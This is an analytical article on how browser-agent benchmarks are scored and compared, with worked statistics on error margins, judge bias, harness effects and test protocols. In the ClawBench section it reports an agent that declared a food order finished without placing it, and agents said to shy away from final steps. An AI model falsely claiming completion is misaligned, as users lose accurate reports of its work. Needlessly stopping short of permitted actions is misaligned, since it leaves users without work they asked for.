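The company had recently defended the opposite approach, pass-or-fail judging, for its previous benchmark. Yue (2026), in *Browser Agent Benchmark*, argued that language models tended to give middling scores to successes and failures alike. Zunic later found that changing one setting that shouldn't matter could shift a pass-or-fail judge's results by 20 points on the same runs, while an average score out of 100 moved by half a point. He also warns that his method makes a judge consistent but doesn't make it correct.

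A rubric score is easy to confuse with a success rate. Browser Use's *Best model for browser agents* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol 81.3 out of 100, but this doesn't mean that the model completed 81.3% of the tasks. Yue writes that the leading models complete fewer than 10% of tasks of this kind perfectly, and in his example rubric, a run with 80 points still fails. A customer who needs a finished job may care more about how often a model completes tasks perfectly than about its rubric score.

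The leaderboard covers 17 models and uses two harnesses. Models from other companies ran in BrowserCode, an open-source harness, while Browser Use's own agent ran in the Browser Use harness and scored 72.9. The scores of GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro (76.7) are therefore more comparable with each other than with the score of Browser Use's agent.

Browser Use presents its agent as the best value, at 11 cents per task against $1.92 for GPT-6.1 Sol. It says no other setting scores higher for the same price or less. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 74.0 for 12 cents, so the claim depends on a difference of one cent. The costs cover only the model, not the browser or search.

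The way Browser Use selected its tasks may also favor some models. To keep only hard tasks, Browser Use removed those that MiniMax M3 usually solved. The newer, related model MiniMax M3.1 Flash came last with 50.6 points. It may be weak, but tasks chosen because MiniMax M3 fails them could also be unusually hard for models trained in a similar way. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is on the leaderboard too, with 69.6 points, and was one of the nine models whose attempts informed the rubrics.

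Browser Use has since run a better-controlled test on 100 of the tasks, comparing four tools for operating a browser while keeping the agent, model, judge and type of cloud browser the same. According to Browser Use's *browser-harness*, each task got one run, and the testers repeated it only if the browser, the judge or the test program failed. They also published how often that happened, from zero times for one tool to six for another. Browser Use's *Benchmarks* ranks the tools by work completed per token, the unit of text a model processes, and lists the company's own tool first.

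The same page still ranks agents using scores from different graders. Its ranking of shopping agents on 500 stores puts Browser Use first with 91.8% and includes competitors' scores marked "self-graded", with a note below that reads "Graders differ."

### ClawBench

ClawBench comes mainly from university researchers, including groups at Waterloo, British Columbia and Carnegie Mellon. It tests whether agents can complete everyday tasks that change something on a live website, such as ordering food or applying for a job. Most testers avoid these tasks because a successful agent would place a real order or submit a real application.

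The researchers solved this problem by blocking the last step. A person first completed each task and marked the request that would make it final, such as the one the browser sends when the user clicks "place order". A browser extension then stops that request before it leaves the computer. In 153 runs by people, it caught every final request and didn't interfere with ordinary browsing. The test still can't show whether the website would have accepted the order.

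*33%！Claude、GPT、Gemini 在真实网站上集体翻车，ClawBench 把 AI agent 打回原形* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the results for eight models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about 33% of the tasks, the open-weight model Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks.

The report appeared in September 2026, but its results are older. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* (2026) already gave 33.3% as the top score in May, and newer models have come out since, so the 33% doesn't reliably show what agents could do in the autumn.

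GPT-5.4's 6.5% on ClawBench is hard to reconcile with its 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web. ClawBench's tasks are different and websites often blocked the agents, but the model also stopped early. It made 13 tool calls per task on average, compared with 61 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ended 85 of the 153 tasks itself. In one run, it put food in a DoorDash cart and declared the task finished without trying to place the order. A different prompt might have kept it working, so the low score may partly reflect a poor fit between the model and the harness.

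The report attributes many failures to the agents' reluctance to take the final step, but its main example doesn't support this very well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to buy a product from a cosmetics shop, and the recording ends while the model is typing the street address, before it reaches the order button. A technical fault or a limit on the run could also explain the failure.

ClawBench's developers have no agent of their own to promote, and anyone can download the recorded runs and judge them again. Zunic's experiment with 11 judges shows how useful this rejudging is. But in May 2026, TIGER-Lab made a second set of tasks the default, switched to a more lenient judge and added support for six harnesses. A score from the new version can't be ranked with the earlier 33.3% unless someone judges both sets of runs by the same rules and accounts for the different tasks.

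## How large must a difference be to mean anything?

On Online-Mind2Web, Hark's agent leads Browser Use's by two tasks out of 300. On WebVoyager, Browser Use's early agent scored 2.1 points more than Operator. Luck could produce leads of this size even if every company had used the same judge and harness, because a benchmark contains a small sample of the tasks people might give an agent. An agent can also solve a task one day and fail it the next.

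### The margin of error of one score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger set that nobody sees. The score is then an estimate of the success rate on the larger set, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

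The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors above and below the measured success rate. If testers drew many samples of tasks and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Result | Score | Tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use on WebVoyager | 89.1% | 586 | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| Operator on WebVoyager | 87% | 608 | 1.4 points | ±2.7 points |
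| Operator on Online-Mind2Web | 61.3% | 300 | 2.8 points | ±5.5 points |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 in Kura's test | 56% | 50 | 7.0 points | ±13.8 points |

Operator's margin of error would be ±2.6 points if OpenAI had counted all 643 tasks. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

The formula is unreliable near 100%. It gives a margin of error of zero for Blink's perfect score on Online-Mind2Web, but an agent with a true success rate of 99% would solve all 300 tasks about one time in 20.

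### The margin of error of a lead

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score, because both contain errors. If the errors are independent:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

For Browser Use and Operator this gives 1.9 points, so Browser Use's lead is 2.1 points with a margin of ±3.7. The true difference could be anywhere from a 1.6-point lead for Operator to a 5.8-point lead for Browser Use. This range doesn't account for any differences in task lists or judges.

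Kura's agent led Claude by 31 points, with a margin of ±14. Luck can't explain that lead, although the different harnesses might. By contrast, HAL's *AssistantBench* table ranks 15 models on one run each of only 33 tasks. First-placed o3 leads GPT-5 by 3.6 points, and the formula gives a margin of about ±23. That margin is probably somewhat too wide, since the benchmark gives partial credit, but chance could still easily have produced a lead this small.

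A tester can also calculate in advance how many tasks a comparison needs. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same questions, and their answers don't vary by chance. Detecting a true difference of three points 80% of the time then takes about 970 questions. With the amount of random variation Miller assumes in another example, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions with one attempt each. Few browser benchmarks come close to that size.

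### Tasks that fail together

The simple formula assumes that tasks are independent, but WebVoyager has about 43 tasks per website. An agent that can't operate the calendar on Booking.com will fail many of the tasks there for the same reason, so those 43 tasks provide less information than 43 unrelated ones would.

Miller recommends a clustered standard error for tasks that come in groups. For each website, take *D*, the number of tasks the agent solved there minus the number its overall success rate would predict. With *G* websites:

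clustered standard error = √(*D*₁² + *D*₂² + … + *D*²ɢ) / *n*

Operator solved 68.6% of 535 tasks from the revised WebVoyager, for which the simple formula gives a margin of ±3.9 points. But its success rate varied by website, which widens the margin. It solved all 35 tasks on Apple's website, 11 more than expected from its average, and about 12 fewer than expected on Booking.com. Even if its results on every other website matched its average exactly, those two would raise the margin to about ±6 points.

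In Miller's data, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, but raised it by only 10% on another. The effect should be smaller for Online-Mind2Web than for WebVoyager, because Online-Mind2Web has only about two tasks per website.

The wider margin is right for a reader who wants to know how an agent would do on other websites. A reader who only cares about these 15 sites can treat them as fixed and use a narrower margin.

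### How much scores change between runs

The simple formula already allows for luck that affects each task separately, but not for luck that many tasks share, such as when Amazon blocks the agent for a whole afternoon. Testers can observe some of this shared luck by running the same agent again.

The single runs in HAL's *Online Mind2Web* table can't provide this evidence. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* gives cost as the reason for not repeating them. An evaluation on this benchmark cost more than $450 on average, according to HAL's figures, which are partly overstated.

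The HAL team has since repeated runs on two other benchmarks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains how they measure consistency on a task, where *p̂* is the share of the five runs that succeeded:

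consistency = (2*p̂* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time gets a consistency score of 1. Four successes in five attempts give 0.36, and three give 0.04. HAL's GAIA page, *Benchmark*, lists average consistency scores between 0.58 and 0.84.

These consistency scores can be used to estimate how many percentage points an agent's total score varies between runs. If *C* is the average consistency over *n* tasks and luck on one task doesn't affect another, the standard deviation is √(1.25(1 − *C*) / (4*n*)), where 1.25 corrects for having only five runs. On GAIA's 165 tasks, that is 1.7 points for the most consistent agents and 2.8 for the least consistent. On a benchmark of 300 tasks, the same levels of consistency would give standard deviations of about 1.3 and 2.1 points.

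Other repeated tests found variation of a similar size. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on individual parts of an interface, reports two runs of each agent on 278 tasks. *PersonaTrail* (2026) reports three runs on live websites. The largest set of repeated runs comes from programming. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent configuration ten times on 500 software repairs. Xue and colleagues repeated only the judging by having WebJudge assess the same finished runs three times.

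| Source | What the testers repeated | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Agents on GAIA, five runs | Standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.8 points, calculated from consistency |
| *ComponentBench* | Agents on interface tasks, two runs | Differences of up to 1.4 points |
| *PersonaTrail* | Agents on live websites, three runs | Standard deviation of up to 1.4 points |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Programming agents, ten runs | 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst runs |
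| Xue and colleagues | WebJudge on finished runs, three times | Standard deviation of 1.1 points on average, at most 1.8 |

The WebJudge figure of 1.1 points reflects only the judge's randomness. On 300 tasks, that is about three verdicts, which is already more than Hark's lead over Browser Use.

*PersonaTrail* attributes the variation in its results mainly to changes in the websites, because the models ran at temperature 0. But Bjarnason and colleagues found that the programming agents varied about as much at temperature 0 as at the usual temperatures, so the models may also have caused some of the variation on live websites. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) also lists slow page loads, timeouts and server errors as causes.

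An agent's success rate can also stay the same while many of its results on individual tasks change. One agent in *ComponentBench* solved 52.5% of the tasks in each of two runs, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. About 24 tasks went from success to failure, and as many went from failure to success.

Developers can also use run-to-run variation to raise a score without improving the agent. In one configuration tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of the tasks on average and 26.4% in its best run. A company that ran the test ten times and published the best result would gain 2.5 percentage points.

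### Reruns and new tasks

Averaging several runs makes a score more precise, but only up to a point. Let *V* be the variance that comes from some tasks being harder than others, and *L* the average variance from luck within a task. For *n* tasks with *K* runs each:

(standard error)² = (*V* + *L* / *K*) / *n*

Rerunning an agent on the same tasks reduces only the variance that comes from luck in each run. Adding new tasks also reduces the variance that comes from the choice of tasks. In Miller's example, luck accounts for two thirds of the variance, so even unlimited reruns would leave the remaining third.

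Random variation between runs can account for a fairly small part of the uncertainty in a score. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the 500 programming tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The simple formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for a single run, so variation between runs caused only about a quarter of the variance. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would lower the standard error only to about 1.9 points.

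Notte ran 30 WebVoyager tasks eight times each and scored 79.0%. If luck and difficulty contributed in the same proportions as in Miller's example, the margin of error was about ±9 points, the same as for one run of 72 different tasks. The margin would have been about ±15 points with one run of the 30 tasks and about ±5 with one run of 240 different tasks. The eight runs also show how reliably the agent repeats a success, which a single run can't.

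### Comparing agents task by task

When two agents attempt the same tasks, there is a more precise way to compare them. A task that both solve, or both fail, doesn't help to show which is better. Only the tasks on which they disagree count. If agent A alone solves *b* tasks and agent B alone solves *c*, then:

difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

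In the 2025 study by Xue and colleagues, Operator solved 184 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 solved 169. If we treat the scores as separate samples, Operator leads by 5.0 points, with a margin of error of ±7.9 points. The next table shows two invented examples of how the agents could have reached these totals.

| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
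| Both solved | 159 | 124 |
| Only Operator solved | 25 | 60 |
| Only Claude solved | 10 | 45 |
| Neither solved | 106 | 71 |
| Operator's lead | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Margin of error | ±3.8 points | ±6.7 points |

Luck is unlikely to explain the lead if there are few disagreements, but it could reasonably do so if there are many. McNemar's test uses this idea to calculate how often a split as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur if each disagreement were a coin toss. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the test to check whether a change in settings increases the number of tasks an agent solves in every one of several runs.

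Operator's lead would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the two agents had different results on no more than about 50 to 60 tasks. In *ComponentBench*, a single agent's results differed between runs on 17.3% of tasks, equivalent to 52 out of 300. Two different agents would probably differ more often, so Operator's lead may well be luck. Readers can check this using the human verdicts for each task, which the Ohio State group has published.

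This check is mostly impossible for the WebVoyager scores of 2024 and 2025. The companies counted different tasks, and among the five early agents only Skyvern is known to have published all its runs. Two percentages aren't enough, because in the table above the same pair leads to opposite conclusions.

The totals alone show that Online-Mind2Web has no clear winner. Hark's agent solved 293 tasks and Browser Use's solved 291. In the best case for Hark, its agent solved every task that Browser Use's did and two more. If the agents were equally good, Hark's would win both of those tasks by chance one time in four, so even this result would be weak evidence. An agent that is behind on no task must still be ahead on at least six to pass the 95% threshold. A lead of less than two percentage points on a 300-task benchmark therefore cannot pass with one run per agent.

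### Errors that more tasks don't reduce

All of these margins describe random error, which shrinks as a tester adds tasks. Adding tasks does not reduce systematic error, which shifts every result in the same direction. WebJudge with GPT-4o scored Operator's Online-Mind2Web runs 10.5 points higher than humans did. Four times as many tasks would halve the random margin from about ±5.5 points to ±2.8, but the judge's scores would presumably still be about ten points too high. Adding tasks would also not fix the errors caused by removing tasks or by a review that corrects only failures.

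The harness is a source of error only if the reader wants to compare models rather than complete systems. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) used HAL's results to estimate how well nine benchmarks rank complete systems and how well they rank the models inside them. Its measure runs from 0, when the differences between scores are all noise, to 1, when they all reflect lasting differences.

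For complete systems, it was between 0.935 and 0.994. That range describes whole rankings, in which some systems are far apart, so small gaps between systems may still be due to chance. On HAL's Online-Mind2Web table, GPT-5 in SeeAct leads Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use by 2.3 points, but the margin of error for that difference is about ±8 points if the scores are treated as separate samples.

For the models alone, the figure on Online-Mind2Web was 0.148, the lowest of the nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues calculate that adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153, because the models' order depends heavily on the harness. The estimate is uncertain because HAL tested only two harnesses on this benchmark. Testing the same models in more harnesses would help establish their order far more than adding tasks would.

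## What would a like-for-like comparison require?

More tasks can't correct for two agents having faced different tests. In a fair comparison, all the agents have:

- the same tasks, with the same wording and dates
- runs in the same period, from the same country and in the same kind of browser
- the same judge with the same instructions
- the same number of attempts and the same limit on steps or time
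- the same rule for runs that a website blocks

A tester must also use the same harness when comparing models and the same model when comparing harnesses.

### Models, harnesses or products

Suppose two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a score can support different conclusions. The four-point lead is evidence about the models if both ran in the same harness, but if each ran in a harness built for it, the lead reflects the combination of model and harness.

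| What the tester varies | What stays the same | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Harness, tasks, judge, limits | Which model works best in this harness? | SeeAct runs in HAL's *Online Mind2Web* table |
| Harness | Model, tasks, judge, limits | Which harness gets the most out of this model? | Browser Use's test of four browser tools |
| Model and harness, in several combinations | Tasks, judge | How much depends on the fit between them? | Emelyanov and colleagues |
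| Complete product | Tasks, judge, time limits, test period | Which product completes more tasks? | The four-agent test for TinyFish |
| Website conditions | One agent, tasks, judge | How well does the agent cope when pages fail? | Kara and colleagues |

Keeping the harness exactly the same is difficult. Model providers accept different formats for describing an agent's tools, so a harness may need small changes for each model. A provider's content filter may also reject a request before the model answers. Zhu and colleagues recommend logging these rejections separately because they aren't direct evidence of what the model can do.

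A like-for-like comparison also needs to define what counts as a step. *WebForge* gives its limit as 50 browser actions per task, but a text-only version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 65.5 actions on the hardest tasks. It averaged 41.4 turns, or exchanges with the model, on those tasks, and one turn can include several actions. The limit therefore probably applied to turns, and a limit on turns favors models that request several actions at once. A limit on time or cost may be fairer for products that work in very different ways.

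### Emergence WebVoyager's protocol

Akkil and colleagues wrote a detailed protocol for comparing complete products on live websites:

1. **Prepare the tasks.** A script fills in the dates just before the test. Every task names its website, and the wording is more precise than in WebVoyager. For example, "book" becomes "find" where the agent only has to find a hotel, and "open now" becomes "open at 10.00AM".
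2. **Run the agent.** The tester records a video, the time taken and the final answer, preferably using an IP address in the United States.
3. **Handle interruptions.** A person may step in only for a CAPTCHA on a website that the task needs. The tester may repeat a run only if the cause of the failure was clearly external, such as an outage. A bug in the agent counts as a failure.
4. **Judge the run.** Two reviewers work independently from written criteria, which list acceptable answers and any actions the agent must take.

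The reviewers' 95.9% agreement is high, but it implies about 22 disagreements over 535 tasks. Operator's score could vary by up to four points depending on how the team settled them, and the paper doesn't describe a rule for doing so.

The protocol also requires 1,070 human verdicts per agent and someone available to solve CAPTCHAs during the runs. At Careerflow's price for Online-Mind2Web, about $11.67 per run, the review alone would cost roughly $6,200 per agent.

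Some conditions remain uncontrolled. The paper sets no step or time limit, so a slow agent can keep trying for longer than a fast one. The run date can also change a task. Booking a hotel 20 days ahead sometimes requires turning a calendar page, and in early December it requires finding a room at Christmas. Help with CAPTCHAs removes one source of noise, but it also lets an agent that often triggers them score as well as one that rarely does, which hides a difference customers would notice.

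### REAL's copies of websites

A tester can avoid CAPTCHAs and pages that change by building copies of websites. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) introduced copies of 11 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, with 112 tasks. The copies have fixed prices, availability and dates, and no CAPTCHAs, and the agent starts each task already logged in.

One task is to rebook the last place the user stayed in London and message the landlord about it. For tasks that change something on a site, a program checks whether the differences between the site's stored data before and after the run match the expected changes. For questions, a language model grades the answer with a task-specific rubric. On tasks that combine the two, the agent must pass both checks.

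People given three minutes per task completed 96.4% of the tasks. The best model in the standard harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, completed 41.07%, and Anthropic's own computer-use agent completed 42.9%. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, which had scored 87% on WebVoyager, completed only 7.1%. The tasks differ from WebVoyager's, but a score that low probably also reflects a poor fit between the agent and the test set-up.

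Checking results with a program isn't necessarily more accurate than having a language model judge them. Kara and colleagues used REAL's language-model judge for all 112 tasks because they considered it more accurate than the program's check of stored data.

Scores on REAL have since risen a great deal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a page that collects results for individual tasks, has Claude Sonnet 4.5 in first place with 74.7%. But it also has higher scores for several systems that Garg and colleagues had already tested:

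| System | Garg and colleagues | Higher entry at Stanford AIMS Lab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 41.1% | 71.8% | 30.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.4% | 67.8% | 29.4 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12.5% | 44.4% | 31.9 points |
| Anthropic's computer-use agent | 42.9% | 72.7% | 29.8 points |

The four systems differ widely in strength, yet each gained about 30 points, so the tasks, the harness or the checks must have changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is also only three points ahead of the higher entry for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the rise from 41% to 75% is therefore not evidence of better models.

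Different task sets are a likely cause. The Stanford page covers 233 tasks instead of 112, and some results are missing. The score of 74.73% doesn't match a whole number of successes out of either 233 or 112 tasks. AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, the toolkit for running REAL, includes two versions of the tasks and uses the older one by default. It also accepts custom agents and can reuse saved results instead of rerunning a task. A REAL score, like a WebVoyager score, should be reported with its task version, harness and step limit.

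*Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a release of WebArena with better version control. Its developers audited the tasks and reference answers, and they track every change to the benchmark data.

### WebForge's generated sites

Copying websites by hand takes time. *WebForge*, published in April 2026, introduces a system in which language models plan a task, build a small website for it and add pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. Another model then follows the planned solution in a browser to check that it works. Of 1,260 candidate tasks, 934 passed.

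One task is to book a wedding venue in May 2026. The agent has to find a date in one of the two cheaper price bands on a color-coded calendar, check on a second chart that the white roses will be in bloom, and choose a Saturday if possible. Only May 16 meets all the conditions. With catering for 80 guests and a 10% fee, the total is $11,440.

At the end, the agent reports the price and a confirmation code. On tasks like this one, the website calculates the code from the agent's choices, and wrong choices can produce a misleading code. The judge only has to compare the agent's answer with the correct answer stored for the task, which is much easier than interpreting a long series of screenshots.

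Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 75.9%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 69.9%. In the wedding example, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the task and Claude Opus 4.5 revised it. If the same models planned the rest of the benchmark, they may have produced tasks that suit their own model families, though no one has tested this.

*WebForge* notes that Browser Use's benchmark ranks Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a GPT-5 model in the same order, and takes this as evidence that its own results carry over to real websites. This is weak evidence, because three models would fall in the same order by chance one time in six, and the two benchmarks tested different versions of GPT-5.

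### Live sites or copies?

Supporters of testing on copies of websites argue that a test on a live site can never be repeated exactly. According to *TimeWarp* (2026), sites will probably also tighten their measures against bots. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) argues that failures on a live site include both what the agent couldn't do and what the site didn't allow. Copies remove most of these problems, and an agent can place an order on one without spending money.

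Supporters of live tests reply that copies leave out much of what makes the web difficult. Akkil and colleagues list advanced date pickers, endlessly scrolling pages and content embedded from other sites. TIGER-Lab also mentions designs that steer users towards choices they didn't intend, which occur naturally on real websites. *WebForge* acknowledges that its shops have at most hundreds of products, while a real shop may have millions, and that its static pages can't reproduce flight availability that changes by the second.

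An agent's results can vary between runs even when the website is fixed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes 1,800 tasks on ten fully predictable sites, with the same browser window size and a limit of 50 turns for every agent. But one of the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, as its developer recommended, so its results could still vary.

Direct comparisons between copies and real sites are rare. *ShopGym* (2026) reports that GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash had similar success rates on real online shops and on copies with invented products. This supports using copies, at least for shops and when the copies closely follow the originals.

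In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models attempted 149 tasks on ten generated websites, first without disturbances and then with them. The table gives the share of checkpoints passed, which counts partial progress, so it isn't a success rate.

| Model | No disturbance | Some actions fail | Pop-ups | Buttons need a double click, without notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 54.0% | 50.3% | 33.7% |
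| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3% | 51.3% | 49.0% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.5% | 47.5% | 45.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.5% | 45.5% | 39.8% | 23.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pop-ups lowered the scores of these four models by 10 to 16 points. The top three stayed in the same order, but GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to sixth. Clean copies may therefore exaggerate what agents can do while distorting their ranking less. The size of the drop depends on how severe the disturbances are, and Bai and colleagues made actions fail with a probability of 35%, a far higher rate than on most websites.

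Copies of websites are better for comparing models or harnesses, because the tester can give each one exactly the same pages. A customer who wants to know how often a product will finish a job still needs a test on live sites, with their blocks and pop-ups.

### What to publish with a score

Most readers can't run these tests themselves, so they depend on what the maker publishes. The minimum is:

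| What to publish | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The task list, with every removal and edit | Compare agents on the tasks they share |
| The judge's model and instructions, and any human corrections | Judge another agent's runs in the same way |
| Attempts per task, the step limit and the definition of a step | Separate first-attempt successes from later ones |
| Exact versions of the model and harness | Rerun the same agent while those versions are available |
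| The date, country and type of browser | Look for effects of website changes and location |
| Blocked tasks, reruns and human help | Recalculate the score with blocked runs as failures |
| Every trajectory, including failures | Check the verdicts or use a different judge |

Akkil and colleagues also ask for completion times. When a task becomes impossible, they want the benchmark's maintainers to remove it and recalculate every earlier score. This is simple if each agent's maker has published a result for every task, but impossible if the maker has published only an overall percentage.

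Trajectories matter most when an agent can no longer be run. According to Steel, the GPT-4V version behind the original WebVoyager agent was retired in December 2024, and browser-control's developer warns that the availability of Claude Fable 5 changed after its test. However, publishing everything may let later models learn the answers from their training data.

### Comparing Skyvern and Alumnium

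Skyvern published every run from its January 2025 test, including the agent's actions and reasons, along with the full task list and a record of its edits to the tasks. A reader can look up a failure, leave out the tasks that Skyvern made easier, or have another judge assess the runs. Readers can't do any of this when a maker publishes only a score.

Alumnium, which scored 98.5% in March 2026, also has open code. Steel links to Alumnium's repository and lists the agent's two models, the version of its browser tool, and the judge, GPT-5. No whole number of successes out of 643 gives 98.5%, so Alumnium probably counted fewer tasks.

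According to Steel, browser-control uses Alumnium's judge but runs it on GPT-5.5. Browser-control's developer excluded four tasks as currently impossible, and the agent solved 610 of the remaining 615. If those four counted as failures, its score would be 610 out of 619, or 98.5%, the same as Alumnium's. Without the developer's record of the exclusions, readers couldn't see how much first place depends on those four tasks.

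Readers can also use published runs to make two tests more alike, but mostly by making them stricter. For example, to compare Skyvern with an agent limited to 25 steps, they could count only the successes Skyvern reached within 25 steps. But they can't continue a run that stopped too early, add a task that a tester removed, or check a page that the tester didn't screenshot.

Even with complete records from both companies, the 12.7-point gap between Skyvern and Alumnium would be hard to interpret. The tests took place 14 months apart, and the websites had changed between them. Skyvern used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while Alumnium used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 nano. Skyvern also ran its browsers in its own cloud, where websites may be more likely to block them.

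A new test could settle whether one of the two harnesses works better than the other with a given model. Steel lists both as open source, so a tester could run them with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every role, on the same tasks and the same day, and have one judge assess all the runs.
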